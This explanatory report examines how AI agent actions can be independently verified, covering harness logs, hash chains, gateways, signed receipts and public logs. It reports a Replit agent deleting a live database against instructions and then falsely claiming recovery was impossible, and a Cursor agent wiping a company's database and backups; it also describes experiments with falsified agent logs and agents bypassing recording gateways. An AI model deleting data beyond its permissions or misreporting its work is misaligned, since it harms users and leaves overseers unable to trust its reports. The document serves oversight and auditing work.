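# Third-Party Verification of AI Agent Actions, and Why Few Organisations Use It

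## What third-party verification of an agent's actions is

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions such as sending messages, changing records, moving money and running code. Third-party verification of an agent's actions means that someone who neither operates nor supplies the agent checks what it did. The checker normally works from records after the event, much as a financial auditor compares a company's books with confirmations from outsiders. Few operators, the organisations that deploy agents and are responsible for them, use such a check, and most rely on their own logs and staff.

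### An agent that sends email

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses invented records to build a teaching example in which a firm gives an agent access to one folder of documents about a client's case. The agent may read the folder, summarise it and email documents to people outside the firm. The example contains nearly every element a verifier has to deal with.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to send the summary to outside counsel. The model produces only text, so it cannot send the email itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details the tool needs. In this case, the tool sends email, and the details are the recipient, subject, body and attachment. Another piece of software, the harness, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which then picks the next step. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold,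 and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop.

The harness, which carries out the agent's actions, also writes the agent log, a file that lists the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of this record in every one.

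The email is also recorded outside the agent's log. The firm's mail gateway, the server that carries all outgoing mail, logs each delivery. If the firm's rules require a person's approval, an authorisation server issues a permission, called a grant, and logs who approved what. The recipient's mail system has a copy of the message. One email can leave four records, each written by a different system. Zhao's auditor works with three of them, all from inside the firm: the operator supplies the agent log, the identity team exports the grant log, and the IT department exports the gateway log.

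Nobody looks at any of this until something goes wrong. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, hypothetical agent whose email draws a complaint the next day because it disclosed information it should not have. People now want to know what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that nobody can answer those questions with confidence in most deployed systems.

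### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every proposal for better records includes two tools from cryptography. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that share the same string. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares the string to a fingerprint in its glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function*. A digital signature, according to NIST's *digital signature*, is a string that the signer computes with a private key. Others use the matching public key to check where a message came from and that nobody has altered it.

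In the email case, the gateway computes the hash of every attachment it delivers. If the agent log holds the same hash, a verifier can establish that both entries concern the same document without reading it. When the authorisation server signs its grants, an outsider with the public key can confirm that a grant came from that server, and the server's owner will find it hard to deny issuing it.

A hash chain applies the idea to a whole log. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits entry 40, the hash stored in entry 41 no longer matches. Whoever controls the entire log can hide an edit by recomputing every later entry, so a checkpoint, which is a fingerprint of the log at a given moment, is useful mainly when another party holds it.

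A record can pass every check and still be false, because a harness that writes a false entry can also hash and sign it. Dai and colleagues call this kind of protection a seal, and it covers only what happens to the record after it is written.

### Testing, monitoring, internal audit and verification

Firms already check their agents in several ways, and it is easy to take one kind of check for another.

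Before release, the developer, or a laboratory that it hires, tests the agent by giving it a set of tasks under controlled conditions and measuring how it does. A good result is a reason to expect good behaviour, but it cannot show what the agent sent on a particular day, partly because the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out. Testing also happens before the details of an action exist. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) follows a single agent email step by step and notes that the exact combination of recipient, subject and body did not exist until the model composed it, so nobody could have listed it in advance.

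ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that sets the vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, distinguishes validation from verification. Validation can confirm a claim about an intended future use, while verification can confirm a claim about events that have already occurred. An outside laboratory that tests a model before release may well be a third party, but it has not verified any action of the deployed agent.

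Monitoring happens while the agent works, and the operator usually does it. Commercial products such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect the prompts, the model's reasoning and its choice of tools from inside the agent's own process. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, accepts that engineers need this data to debug an agent, but objects to treating it as proof, because in a buggy or hijacked agent the code that misbehaves also writes the trace. Some monitors also check each tool call against a policy before allowing or blocking it. Such a monitor can stop an email from being sent, which a later audit cannot do, and Nian and colleagues add that it leaves better records for the audit. But it is designed to control the agent while it runs, and its records may not convince an outsider later.

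Internal audit comes closest to third-party verification. Internal auditors compare what happened with stated criteria and try to be unbiased, but they work for the organisation. *Glossary Comparison* (2024), from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), defines internal auditing as an independent and objective service meant to add value and improve an organisation's operations. IIA Nederland's *The IIA publishes updated Statements of Position* also ties the auditors' independence to the reliability of the information that boards and management receive. An internal auditor may have no connection with the team that runs the agent, and may write a scathing report about it, but the organisation's clients will usually see that report only if the organisation decides to show it to them.

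Hiring outsiders does not by itself make verification third-party. A firm can outsource its entire internal audit function, and the IIA still counts the work as internal audit. Under ISO/IEC's general rule, a consultant who acts on behalf of an organisation and under its control is performing a first-party activity, just as an employee would be. A hired audit firm can therefore be a first or a third party, depending on how much control the client keeps.

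Under ISO/IEC's fairly strict definition, a third party must be independent of whoever provides the thing being checked and must have no interest in it as a user. A customer who checks its supplier's agent is therefore a second party, even though it neither runs nor supplies the agent and has strong reason to check carefully. For checking what an agent did, the most important part of the definition is independence from the operator's control, which a customer generally has.

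### Who writes the record, who holds it, who judges it

Because the labels mislead so easily, it is better to ask about any check who writes the record, who holds it, and who judges it. For the firm's email, the answers might be as follows.

| Check | Who writes the record | Who holds it | Who judges | Record independent of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal log | The harness | The firm | The firm's staff | Nobody |
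| Mail gateway run by the firm | The gateway | The firm's IT department | The firm's staff or internal auditors | The agent |
| Outside record, outside judge | The service that receives the email | That service, or a public log | An auditor whom the firm does not control | The agent and the firm |

Anyone who relies on the internal log is relying on the firm that keeps it. Oswal and Cadeddu consider such a log good enough for debugging but inadequate for a dispute, because the other side has no reason to take the firm's word for what happened.

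The mail gateway is an improvement because the agent cannot edit the gateway's log. If the harness drops an email from its own record, whether through a bug or because an attacker has taken over the agent, the gateway's log still shows the delivery. That gives a firm most of what it needs if it is worried about its agent. But the firm, as the agent's operator, also employs the people who administer the gateway, so the log is not independent of the firm. If the firm wished an email had never existed, for example because a client was suing over it, it would control a log that it had a motive to change.

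Writers on the subject use "independent" in both senses, often without saying which they mean. In Zhao's formal model, the party under audit is the agent and the team that runs it, so a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm counts as an independent writer of records. Figuera would reject that gateway, because Figuera's scheme requires the service that receives the agent's call to sign the record with its own key and does not let a gateway or proxy within the operator's reach sign instead. The two schemes address different threats. Zhao assumes that the other teams keep accurate records, which is reasonable when the concern is a misbehaving agent but not when it is the firm itself. In the worked case, Zhao notes the weakness that no party outside the operator holds a checkpoint of the agent log, and lists giving one to someone else among the remedies on the worksheet.

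An outside party can be dishonest too. Figuera concedes that a receiving service could collude with the operator and sign a false receipt, and that a single receipt would not expose the fraud. An outside party can also record only its own part of the transaction. The recipient's mail system can show that a message arrived and what was in it, but not whether anyone at the firm approved it. The verifier has to check approval with the authorisation server, which the firm runs.

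The three answers can also differ from one another, and much of what people call independent verification is only partly independent. An outside auditor who reads only the agent log is independent, but relies on evidence the audited side controls. Dai and colleagues call a record backed only by its own writer "hearsay". In the opposite case, a firm's accountants compare the agent's payments with the bank's statement, so the record is independent but the accountants are not. This may satisfy the firm yet leave a suspicious customer unpersuaded until the customer sees the statement too.

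The system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe, which their company builds, is also only partly external. A customer can export the evidence and check it with a separate tool, without involving the vendor's systems, but the signing still happens on the vendor's side. Oswal and Cadeddu say that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who had kept an earlier export could show that this had happened.

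### What a verifier may have to establish

A request to verify what an agent did can mean at least four things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The simplest thing a third party can verify is that an action happened. A delivery entry at the gateway, with an attachment hash that matches the agent log, is good evidence that this document went to this address at this time. If the dispute is with the firm, the recipient's copy is better evidence.

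To show that somebody authorised the action, the verifier also needs evidence that a person with the right to approve it did so before the email went out, and that the approval covered this recipient and this attachment. An entry in the agent log recording that a user clicked "confirm" is weak evidence, because the agent's own interface wrote it. A grant in the authorisation server's log is stronger evidence, and the dispute over one of the emails in Zhao's case depends on that difference.

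An authorised email can still break a policy, for instance if a partner approves it but the firm's rules forbid sending that kind of document at all. To judge this, the verifier needs the text of the policy as it stood that day and records detailed enough to apply it to. Whether an action complies can also depend on its context. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets approval at the second attempt. A verifier who sees only the final email cannot distinguish a clean run from an attempt to get round the rule. Some policies cannot be checked from such records at all. Zhao gives the example of a rule that a message "discloses no identifying information", which nobody can verify from tool names and recipient addresses.

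The hardest part of verification is showing that nothing is missing from the agent's log. Financial auditors call this completeness and have long treated it separately from occurrence, which is whether the recorded events took place. Confirming that ten logged emails were sent is not evidence that there was no eleventh. The verifier needs a second record that every email had to enter, such as the log of a gateway the agent cannot bypass, and has to check that each entry in either record appears in the other. This check covers only the actions that the second record captures. If the agent could also post files to a website, a perfect match between its log and the mail gateway's would not show whether it had done so. Receipts from outside services have the same limit. Figuera acknowledges that the owner of an agent with no receipts cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere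 that issues none.

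## What an organisation's own logs can and cannot prove

When someone complains about an email the agent sent, the firm usually opens the agent log first. The log is already on the firm's servers, so no outsider has to agree to hand it over. Whether it can settle the complaint depends a good deal on what the harness recorded.

### What the harness writes down

After the harness runs the tool call for the email to outside counsel, it writes an entry in the agent log. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines one common format for that entry in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The format is still in development and would treat the email as follows.

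| What an investigator wants to know | Where the information comes from | Place in the tool-call entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool ran | The model's tool call | Recommended |
| Whether the call failed | The tool | Required if there was an error |
| Recipient, subject, body and attachment | The model's tool call | Only if the operator opts in |
| What the tool returned | The tool | Only if the operator opts in |
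| Who approved the email | An approval screen or the authorisation server | No field |
| Why the agent sent it | The user's request and the firm's policy | No field |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the entry shows that the agent used the email tool but not who received the message. OpenTelemetry deliberately leaves out the contents of calls because they may be sensitive, and recording them can raise storage costs and conflict with privacy rules. Some tools may leave no entry at all, because developers have to add the recording code themselves for any tool that automatic recording does not cover.

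A log entry with too little detail can make a question unanswerable. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits both the query and the data that came back. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never holds, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, a firm that forbids emails to journalists cannot check compliance from a log that omits recipients.

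Standards writers have started to set minimum contents for logs. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has adopted the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). The IETF (2026) text requires an audit event to identify the agent, the user it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the authorisation decision and the time, among other things. The record must also be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. But Zhao points out that the list does not require the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient.

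The reason for an action is harder to record, partly because people mean different things by it. It may mean the request and the policy that justified the email. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a tool history can show that a message was sent but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) similarly write in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events without consistently representing what the user intended or how permissions changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the instruction behind each call together with its approval status and the policy rule that matched.

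The reason for an action could also mean the model's reasoning before it acted. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder they built for agents, which deliberately leaves out that text. They argue that reasoning traces vary between models and versions and raise privacy and intellectual property problems, and that a model's supplier may forbid customers to log them.

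### How a hash chain works

Even if the harness writes full entries, someone could change them later. The standard protection is a hash chain, in which each entry stores the hash of the one before. Bindschaedler and colleagues write this as eᵢ.prev = H(eᵢ₋₁), where H is the hash function and "prev" is the field that stores the hash. Since the previous entry includes its own "prev" field, each hash depends on every earlier entry.

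Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a simpler rule. Each entry's content has a number. Multiplying the previous entry's stored fingerprint by three, adding the content number and keeping the last two digits gives the entry's fingerprint. This rule offers no security, since anyone can find two entries with the same fingerprint, but the chain works in the same way.

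| Entry | Action | Content number | Stored fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the client's folder | 12 | 00 | 12 |
| 2 | Wrote a summary | 45 | 12 | 81 |
| 3 | Emailed the summary to a reporter | 31 | 81 | 74 |
| 4 | Emailed the summary to outside counsel | 58 | 74 | 80 |
| 5 | Finished the task | 20 | 80 | 60 |

For entry 3, three times 81 plus 31 is 274, so the fingerprint is 74. To check the log, a verifier recomputes each fingerprint and compares it with the one stored in the next entry.

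Suppose an employee wants to hide the email to the reporter and changes the recipient in entry 3 to a colleague. The content number becomes 49, and the fingerprint becomes 92. Entry 4 still holds 74, so the check fails there and the verifier knows someone has altered the log. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that, in general, a check exposes a change to any entry except the last, provided whoever makes it cannot recompute the entries that follow.

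An administrator who controls the whole file can change an entry and then update every later entry to match. After changing entry 3, the administrator stores its new fingerprint, 92, in entry 4. Entry 4's fingerprint becomes 34, so the administrator stores 34 in entry 5, whose fingerprint becomes 22. Every comparison now succeeds. The only trace of the rewrite is that the log ends in 22 instead of 60, which can be noticed only if someone kept the 60. A client who received that number on the evening the agent finished can expose the rewrite, but if only the firm's IT department kept it, the administrator may be able to change that copy too.

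Even someone who cannot recompute fingerprints can change the last entry undetected, because no later entry stores its fingerprint. *Bounded Loops* notes that this entry also records the outcome of a run, which makes it the obvious place to turn a failure into a success. If the administrator deletes entries 4 and 5 from the end of the log, the remaining three still form a valid chain, so a verifier needs to know how long the log should be. The log checker in *BioFirewall* (2026) therefore accepts a final fingerprint and an entry count stored elsewhere.

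Adding a secret key to the calculation stops people who can edit the file but do not have the key, though not an operator who has both the key and edit access. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge the same weakness in their signed records.

Entries written since the last outside checkpoint can still be rewritten, so the protection depends on how often the firm sends one. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company can alter. Publishing one for every hundred events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on synthetic agent activity, their full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different verifiers different histories, with no false alarms. But the researchers accept that once an attacker controls the machine, nothing guarantees that new entries are true.

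### Actions that never reach the log

A checkpoint does not help detect an action that was never logged. Suppose that between entries 3 and 4 the agent also emailed the client's contract to the reporter, and the harness did not record it. The log would have the same five rows and still end in 60, so it would match the number a client had kept. Numbering the entries would not help either, because the missing email never received a number.

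The log in this example has integrity because nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, but it is incomplete because an action within its scope is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, which protects only the events that reach it.

Zhao proves that if every log entry comes from the party under audit, the log cannot justify a verdict that all of the agent's actions met the policy, however strong the cryptography. This holds even with signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by an outsider. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and the log lists both. In the other, the agent also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The signatures and checkpoints are computed from the logged entries, so they are identical in both histories.

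An auditor who sees only this material has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Every email had approval" would be wrong in the second history, and "some email lacked approval" would be wrong in the first. The auditor can safely conclude only that the log does not show whether every email had approval. The same argument applies to any log that appears to show full compliance, because the agent's side could have left out a forbidden action.

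The result holds however good the hash function is, but it assumes that a forbidden action could take place without changing any record outside the audited party's control. If every email has to pass through a gateway that another team runs and that logs everything accurately, the assumption is false for email.

A missing entry does not prove that the agent hid something. In one part of Zhao's teaching case, a signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the unlogged email by a route the log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record shows who sent the email.

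### An experiment with 28 runs

Zhao proved that a log can pass verification and still be incomplete. Dai and colleagues produced the same failure in working software. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and changed the harness to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a claim, which the model never made, that the tests had passed. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 runs.

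The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness. It recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started, and every file that changed. They then compared the two logs. Material only in the outside log pointed to an omission, and material only in the harness's log pointed to a fabrication. This comparison flagged all 28.

The chain's score of zero is expected, because the harness computed the chain over its own false entries. The outside log's perfect score calls for more caution, because the researchers knew what they had falsified and used one harness on short coding tasks. For 84 later runs with another company's model, they fixed the comparison rules in advance and altered copies of the records. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the untouched records. In an earlier set of runs, it caught 109 of 115 alterations,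 but with only the exceptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because of one harmless pattern.

The outside log is incomplete too. It records model traffic, so it misses the last output of a run, which never goes back to the model. The experiment also depended on the assumption that whoever ran the outside log was honest. It therefore shows how to catch a faulty or dishonest harness, but not how to settle a dispute with an operator who controls both logs.

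Perhaps the most useful finding was that SWE-agent, another coding agent, left gaps in its records without any interference from the researchers. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness refused the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This and one other cause of refusals affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls did not run, so the gaps hid only attempts, but these would still matter to an investigator who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

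### When the agent's own account is false

A log may also contain false statements from the model, because the harness stores the model's output, including the model's reports on its own work. A hash chain protects these reports whether or not they are true.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted his live database despite an instruction to make no changes. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said that the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that he then tried the rollback and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

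The evidence is stronger for the deletion and the false claim about recovery than for the alleged cover-up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. The successful rollback disproved the claim about recovery. The allegation of a cover-up comes from Lemkin, who published the chat records, but those records cannot show whether the agent meant to deceive anyone or simply produced a wrong answer. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment".

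In another case, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, along with its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and was caused by a single call to the company's cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, later asked the agent to explain itself, and the press treated its answer as a confession. A confession is easier to believe than a denial, but it is also text that a model composed after the event, so an investigator should check it against the record of the call and the state of the database.

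It is therefore important to separate what the agent did from what it said it did, and automated readers may not do so. Dai and colleagues gave one model the 14 records that contained the invented claim about passing tests. The model quoted the claim as the agent's own report every time they asked only what had happened, but flagged all 14 records when they asked whether the record was faithful.

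### What internal logs are good for

Internal logging is still worth doing, partly because it adds little delay and needs little storage. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checks each tool call against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Users would not notice this delay, because a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their full recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or roughly 51 megabytes for 100,000 events. The operator can also start logging without asking any other company to change its systems, and can read the record as soon as the agent acts.

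Logs are also very useful for finding out what went wrong. Dai and colleagues asked three models to name the fault that an agent had been trying to fix. Given the harness's record, a failing test result and the final code changes, the models succeeded in 91, 81 and 74 per cent of runs. Given only the final code, none did better than 17 per cent. The best model did just as well with the record alone, but reached only 64 per cent with just the test result and code changes.

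The same readers were poor at noticing altered records. The best of them flagged 49 per cent of altered copies and 5 per cent of clean ones. A human panel did worse, flagging 37 per cent of altered copies and 10 per cent of clean ones. A developer looking for a bug can tolerate these errors, because usually nobody has tried to deceive them and the next test run will show whether the diagnosis was right.

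An organisation's own logs are also enough for many internal inquiries. If a partner at the firm wants to know which document the agent attached on Tuesday, a log that includes the details of each call will normally show it. *BioFirewall* notes that a hash chain also exposes accidental damage and edits by staff without administrator rights. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audit when it is kept on write-once storage, where nobody can overwrite old entries.

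Even an outsider can use the firm's log as evidence against the firm, because an operator has an obvious reason to leave out a forbidden email and little reason to invent one. In Zhao's model the agent's side never invents actions, so one genuine entry showing a forbidden email is enough to disprove a claim of full compliance. A client suing over the email to the reporter could cite entry 3 in the firm's own log.

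## Records written by parties other than the agent

To show that the agent sent no forbidden emails, the firm needs a record that the harness does not write. Proposals differ mainly in where they put the recorder. It can run beside the agent on the operator's machines, sit at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or belong to the service that receives the action. A recorder further from the operator's machines is harder for the operator to tamper with, but it requires cooperation from more outsiders.

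### A signing layer inside the operator's system

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) puts the recorder as close to the agent as possible by placing a wrapper around the agent's tools. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper hashes the inputs, forwards the call and hashes the result. It sends both hashes, with the tool's name, an identifier and the time, to a separate local service that signs them with its own key. The signed receipt goes into a log, where small models and rule-based checkers compare each action with a written specification of what the agent may do. If an action looks wrong, the system can ask the agent to justify it, pause the agent or block its tools.

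Gupta tested the design on 150 episodes, using agents built on fairly small models. According to the results table, the full system took 11.9 seconds on average to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for a system that monitored ordinary logs and 35.4 seconds with no verifier. Removing the signing layer slowed detection by 13.4 seconds, more than removing any other part. The full system added less than 6.5 per cent to running time.

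The paper's text and table give different figures, so these results warrant caution. The text reports a 12.4 per cent improvement in detection time over log monitoring, but the table's figures imply about 45 per cent. The text gives about six seconds to stop a violation and a false alarm rate below 7 per cent, while the table gives 9.2 seconds and 9 per cent. The table also shows that the receipts allowed a full reconstruction of the agent's actions in only 85 per cent of episodes, which is hard to reconcile with Gupta's claim that no action can escape the wrapper.

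The claim would hold only if the agent could not act outside the wrapper. Gupta's test agents could run code, and a program that an agent writes can open its own network connection. The wrapper would then record a hash of the program but not the messages the program sent.

The design also gives an outsider little protection from the operator. The signing service runs on the operator's machine, so an administrator with access to its key, or anyone who steals it, can sign a false receipt or rebuild the log. Figuera surveyed seven other receipt systems for agents and found that most sign on the operator's side. One of these, Pipelock, signs from a separate process beside the agent and lists signing by an independent third party only as a future feature.

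### Gateways

A gateway handles each call on its way from the agent to a tool. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, designed one to record which job each action belonged to. Suppose two employees give the same agent different jobs at the same time, and it edits files in one system and posts messages in another. The file edits might all belong to one job and the messages to the other, or each job might include both. Mishra and Sharad prove that ordinary logs can fit several of these explanations equally well.

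The gateway attaches the job's identifier and the assigner's identity at each call. It also records the tool, the resource and the kind of action, such as reading or sharing. It treats labels supplied by the agent only as untrusted hints. If a call arrives without a job attached, the gateway records it as "unbound", so an investigator can tell a missing assignment from a missing record.

In a small test that produced about 70,000 events, the extra recording added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. It also added 247 bytes of storage per event. Mishra and Sharad expect both the delay and the storage to increase in full-scale use.

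The gateway does not log actions that bypass it. Mishra and Sharad accept this and leave it to the operator to force all traffic through the gateway. They report that their records assign every action to the right job, but this is true by construction and applies only to actions that passed through the gateway. In their simulation, agents bypassed it with a probability of 5 per cent.

In their 84 runs with another company's model, Dai and colleagues forced traffic through the recording proxy by confining each harness to a closed network with no other exit. No connection succeeded by any other route. They also gave the harness and the outside recorder separate database accounts. A recorder is not independent if the software it monitors can write its entries, and in earlier runs the harness had inherited the credentials for the outside log. It could have inserted entries under the outside recorder's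 name, though none of the five harnesses did.

A gateway can also lose entries after it has recorded them. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and handovers of work. Each recorder numbers its entries, so deleting number 41 leaves a visible jump from 40 to 42. This is more useful than having the harness number the entries, but it doesn't cover channels that have no recorder.

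*Mandato* (2026) describes a good way to test for gaps in a gateway's log. The test involves restarting the gateway and interrupting the services it depends on while an agent works, then counting the calls that reached the tools without being logged. The target is zero, but the test is still planned and has no results yet.

An operator that runs its own gateway can usually alter the log. As a partial remedy, Dai and colleagues compared the outside log with copies kept by the model's provider. They retrieved copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the log byte for byte. When they later tried two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other, though all of these matched too. The provider's copies contain what passed between the harness and the model, so they can't establish what a tool actually did. The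 provider may also have its own interest in a dispute about the agent's behaviour, because it supplies the agent's model.

### Receipts from the receiving service

In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives the agent's call records it, so the record is made outside the operator's systems. The agent must present the service with an authorisation token, a signed credential, on each call. Ordinary email doesn't carry such a token to the recipient, so in this example the agent instead uploads the summary to a document portal run by outside counsel.

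Before the agent starts work, its owner creates a pair of encryption keys, keeps the private key and has the public key written into the token. The token's issuer signs the whole token, so the agent cannot substitute a different key and make the receipts unreadable to the owner.

1. The portal checks the token's signature and accepts or refuses the upload.
2. It writes a receipt containing the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of what it received and what it returned.
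3. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, then signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
4. It submits the signed receipt to a public log, which returns a proof that the receipt is now in the log.
5. When the owner wants to check the agent's activity, the owner hashes the token and asks the log for every receipt filed under that hash.
6. The owner confirms that each receipt names the log that returned it, and checks the proof that the log contains it.
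7. The owner finds the portal's public key in a registry of service identities, checks the signature, decrypts the receipt and reads it.

The owner rejects a receipt that fails any of these checks. Someone who controls the agent and all the operator's machines still cannot forge a receipt, because the portal's private key is not on those machines. But this protection depends on the registry, which in the current version is a signed file that lists each service with its public key. Figuera calls this file a stopgap. Whoever signs it could list a false key.

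The cryptography takes little computing time. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds, and each receipt was 467 bytes. Checking receipts in a large batch took 0.32 milliseconds each, so an owner could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so the figures leave out the time to send receipts over a network. A service could avoid holding up the agent by submitting receipts in the background.

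If someone steals the portal's key, the thief can sign false receipts and give them any date. To decide whether a key was still valid, Sello therefore uses the time the public log added the receipt and ignores the date written inside it. Once the registry lists the stolen key as revoked from noon on Tuesday, the owner rejects any receipt signed with that key and logged from noon onward. Genuine receipts logged before noon remain valid, but so do any forgeries the thief logged before then.

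Collusion is harder to deal with, because a dishonest portal signs with a genuine key. Figuera suggests comparing receipts across services. If a real transaction would have involved a portal, a payment company and a calendar, a receipt from only the portal looks suspicious. This helps only when actions normally involve several services and at least one of them is honest. A service can also sign an old event again as though it had happened twice. Sello counts receipts as one event if they come from the same service under the same token and have the same action, hashes and time to the second.

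Services that do not take part in Sello leave no receipts, and Figuera reports that none had adopted it in 2026. Figuera writes that a related project, Signet, already has tool servers sign their own responses, but the same paper's comparison table marks Signet as lacking signatures from the receiver.

Only the owner can read the receipts, which is another difficulty for third-party verification. Figuera has in mind an owner whose agent runs on somebody else's machines. If a client is in dispute with a firm that owns the agent, the firm holds the decryption key and can choose what to show. The hash of the token is not encrypted, so a client who knew it could at least count the receipts and ask about any that the firm held back. Figuera sketches a version that encrypts each receipt for a regulator as well as the owner, but has not built it.

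### Checkpoints and public logs

Whoever stores signed receipts can still delete one. Public logs address this by letting people check a very long record against one short checkpoint.

They do so with a structure called a Merkle tree. A log of eight receipts, for example, hashes each receipt, then combines the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. Repeating the step leaves two hashes and then one, which is the checkpoint. To show that receipt 3 is included, the log provides the hash of receipt 4, the combined hash of receipts 1 and 2, and the combined hash of receipts 5 to 8. A verifier who has receipt 3 can then compute the final hash and compare it with the checkpoint. The same proof for a log of a million receipts would need about twenty hashes.

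A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. A client who kept yesterday's checkpoint can therefore detect a deletion without storing the log. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

Certificate Transparency applies this method to website certificates, which tie a site's domain to a public key so that browsers can check they have reached the real site. If a certificate authority issues one to an impostor, the site's owner may never hear about it, so authorities submit certificates to public logs that anyone can monitor. Each log returns a signed timestamp. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone who has seen that timestamp can later request proof from the log that it included the certificate. If the log cannot provide proof, the timestamp is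 evidence that the log has misbehaved.

The operator of a log might still show the firm one version and the firm's client another, and both would pass every check. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a logging system for agents, notes that this danger was recognised in Certificate Transparency, but the method for comparing checkpoints was left to later work. NovaFabric's system requires several independent witnesses to sign each checkpoint before a client accepts it, and Sello also relies on witnesses. A dishonest operator would then have to persuade the witnesses to sign conflicting versions.

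*Right to History* puts the number of website certificates protected in this way in the billions, which is an encouraging sign for the technology. The comparison is less encouraging about coverage, because websites have a strong reason to log their certificates. Major browsers refuse certificates that lack the signed timestamps, whereas an upload to a document portal works just as well without a receipt.

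A public log can also fail to return everything it holds. If 20 receipts match the owner's token and the log returns ten, all ten pass their checks and the owner cannot tell that any are missing. Figuera suggests three remedies: the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download and search the entire log, or services could send each receipt to several logs. Sello does not yet guarantee completeness in any of these ways. The IETF has published a general standard for logs of signed statements, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). Figuera chose Sello's signature format to fit that work.

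### Evidence packages

Some systems, including Oswal and Cadeddu's, instead give the customer a file of signed records to check independently. *NovaFabric* packages an agent's whole session in a similar way and adds a trusted timestamp.

A package can be authentic and still contain only part of the record. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that each export must state which period it covers and whether it contains every record from that period. If the software cannot confirm that the package is complete, it should mark it as incomplete. They report that they got this wrong at first and had to fix it.

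In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the agent asks a policy service whether it may send an email, and the signed ledger records the service's decision. A valid package can therefore prove that the system permitted an email to outside counsel, but proving that the agent sent it requires another record, such as the mail gateway's.

The timing of the signature creates a smaller gap. Making the agent wait while each record is signed causes delays when many requests arrive together, so Oswal and Cadeddu suggest answering the agent first and signing shortly afterwards. Until the record is signed, someone could change it without leaving evidence, and the agent may already have acted.

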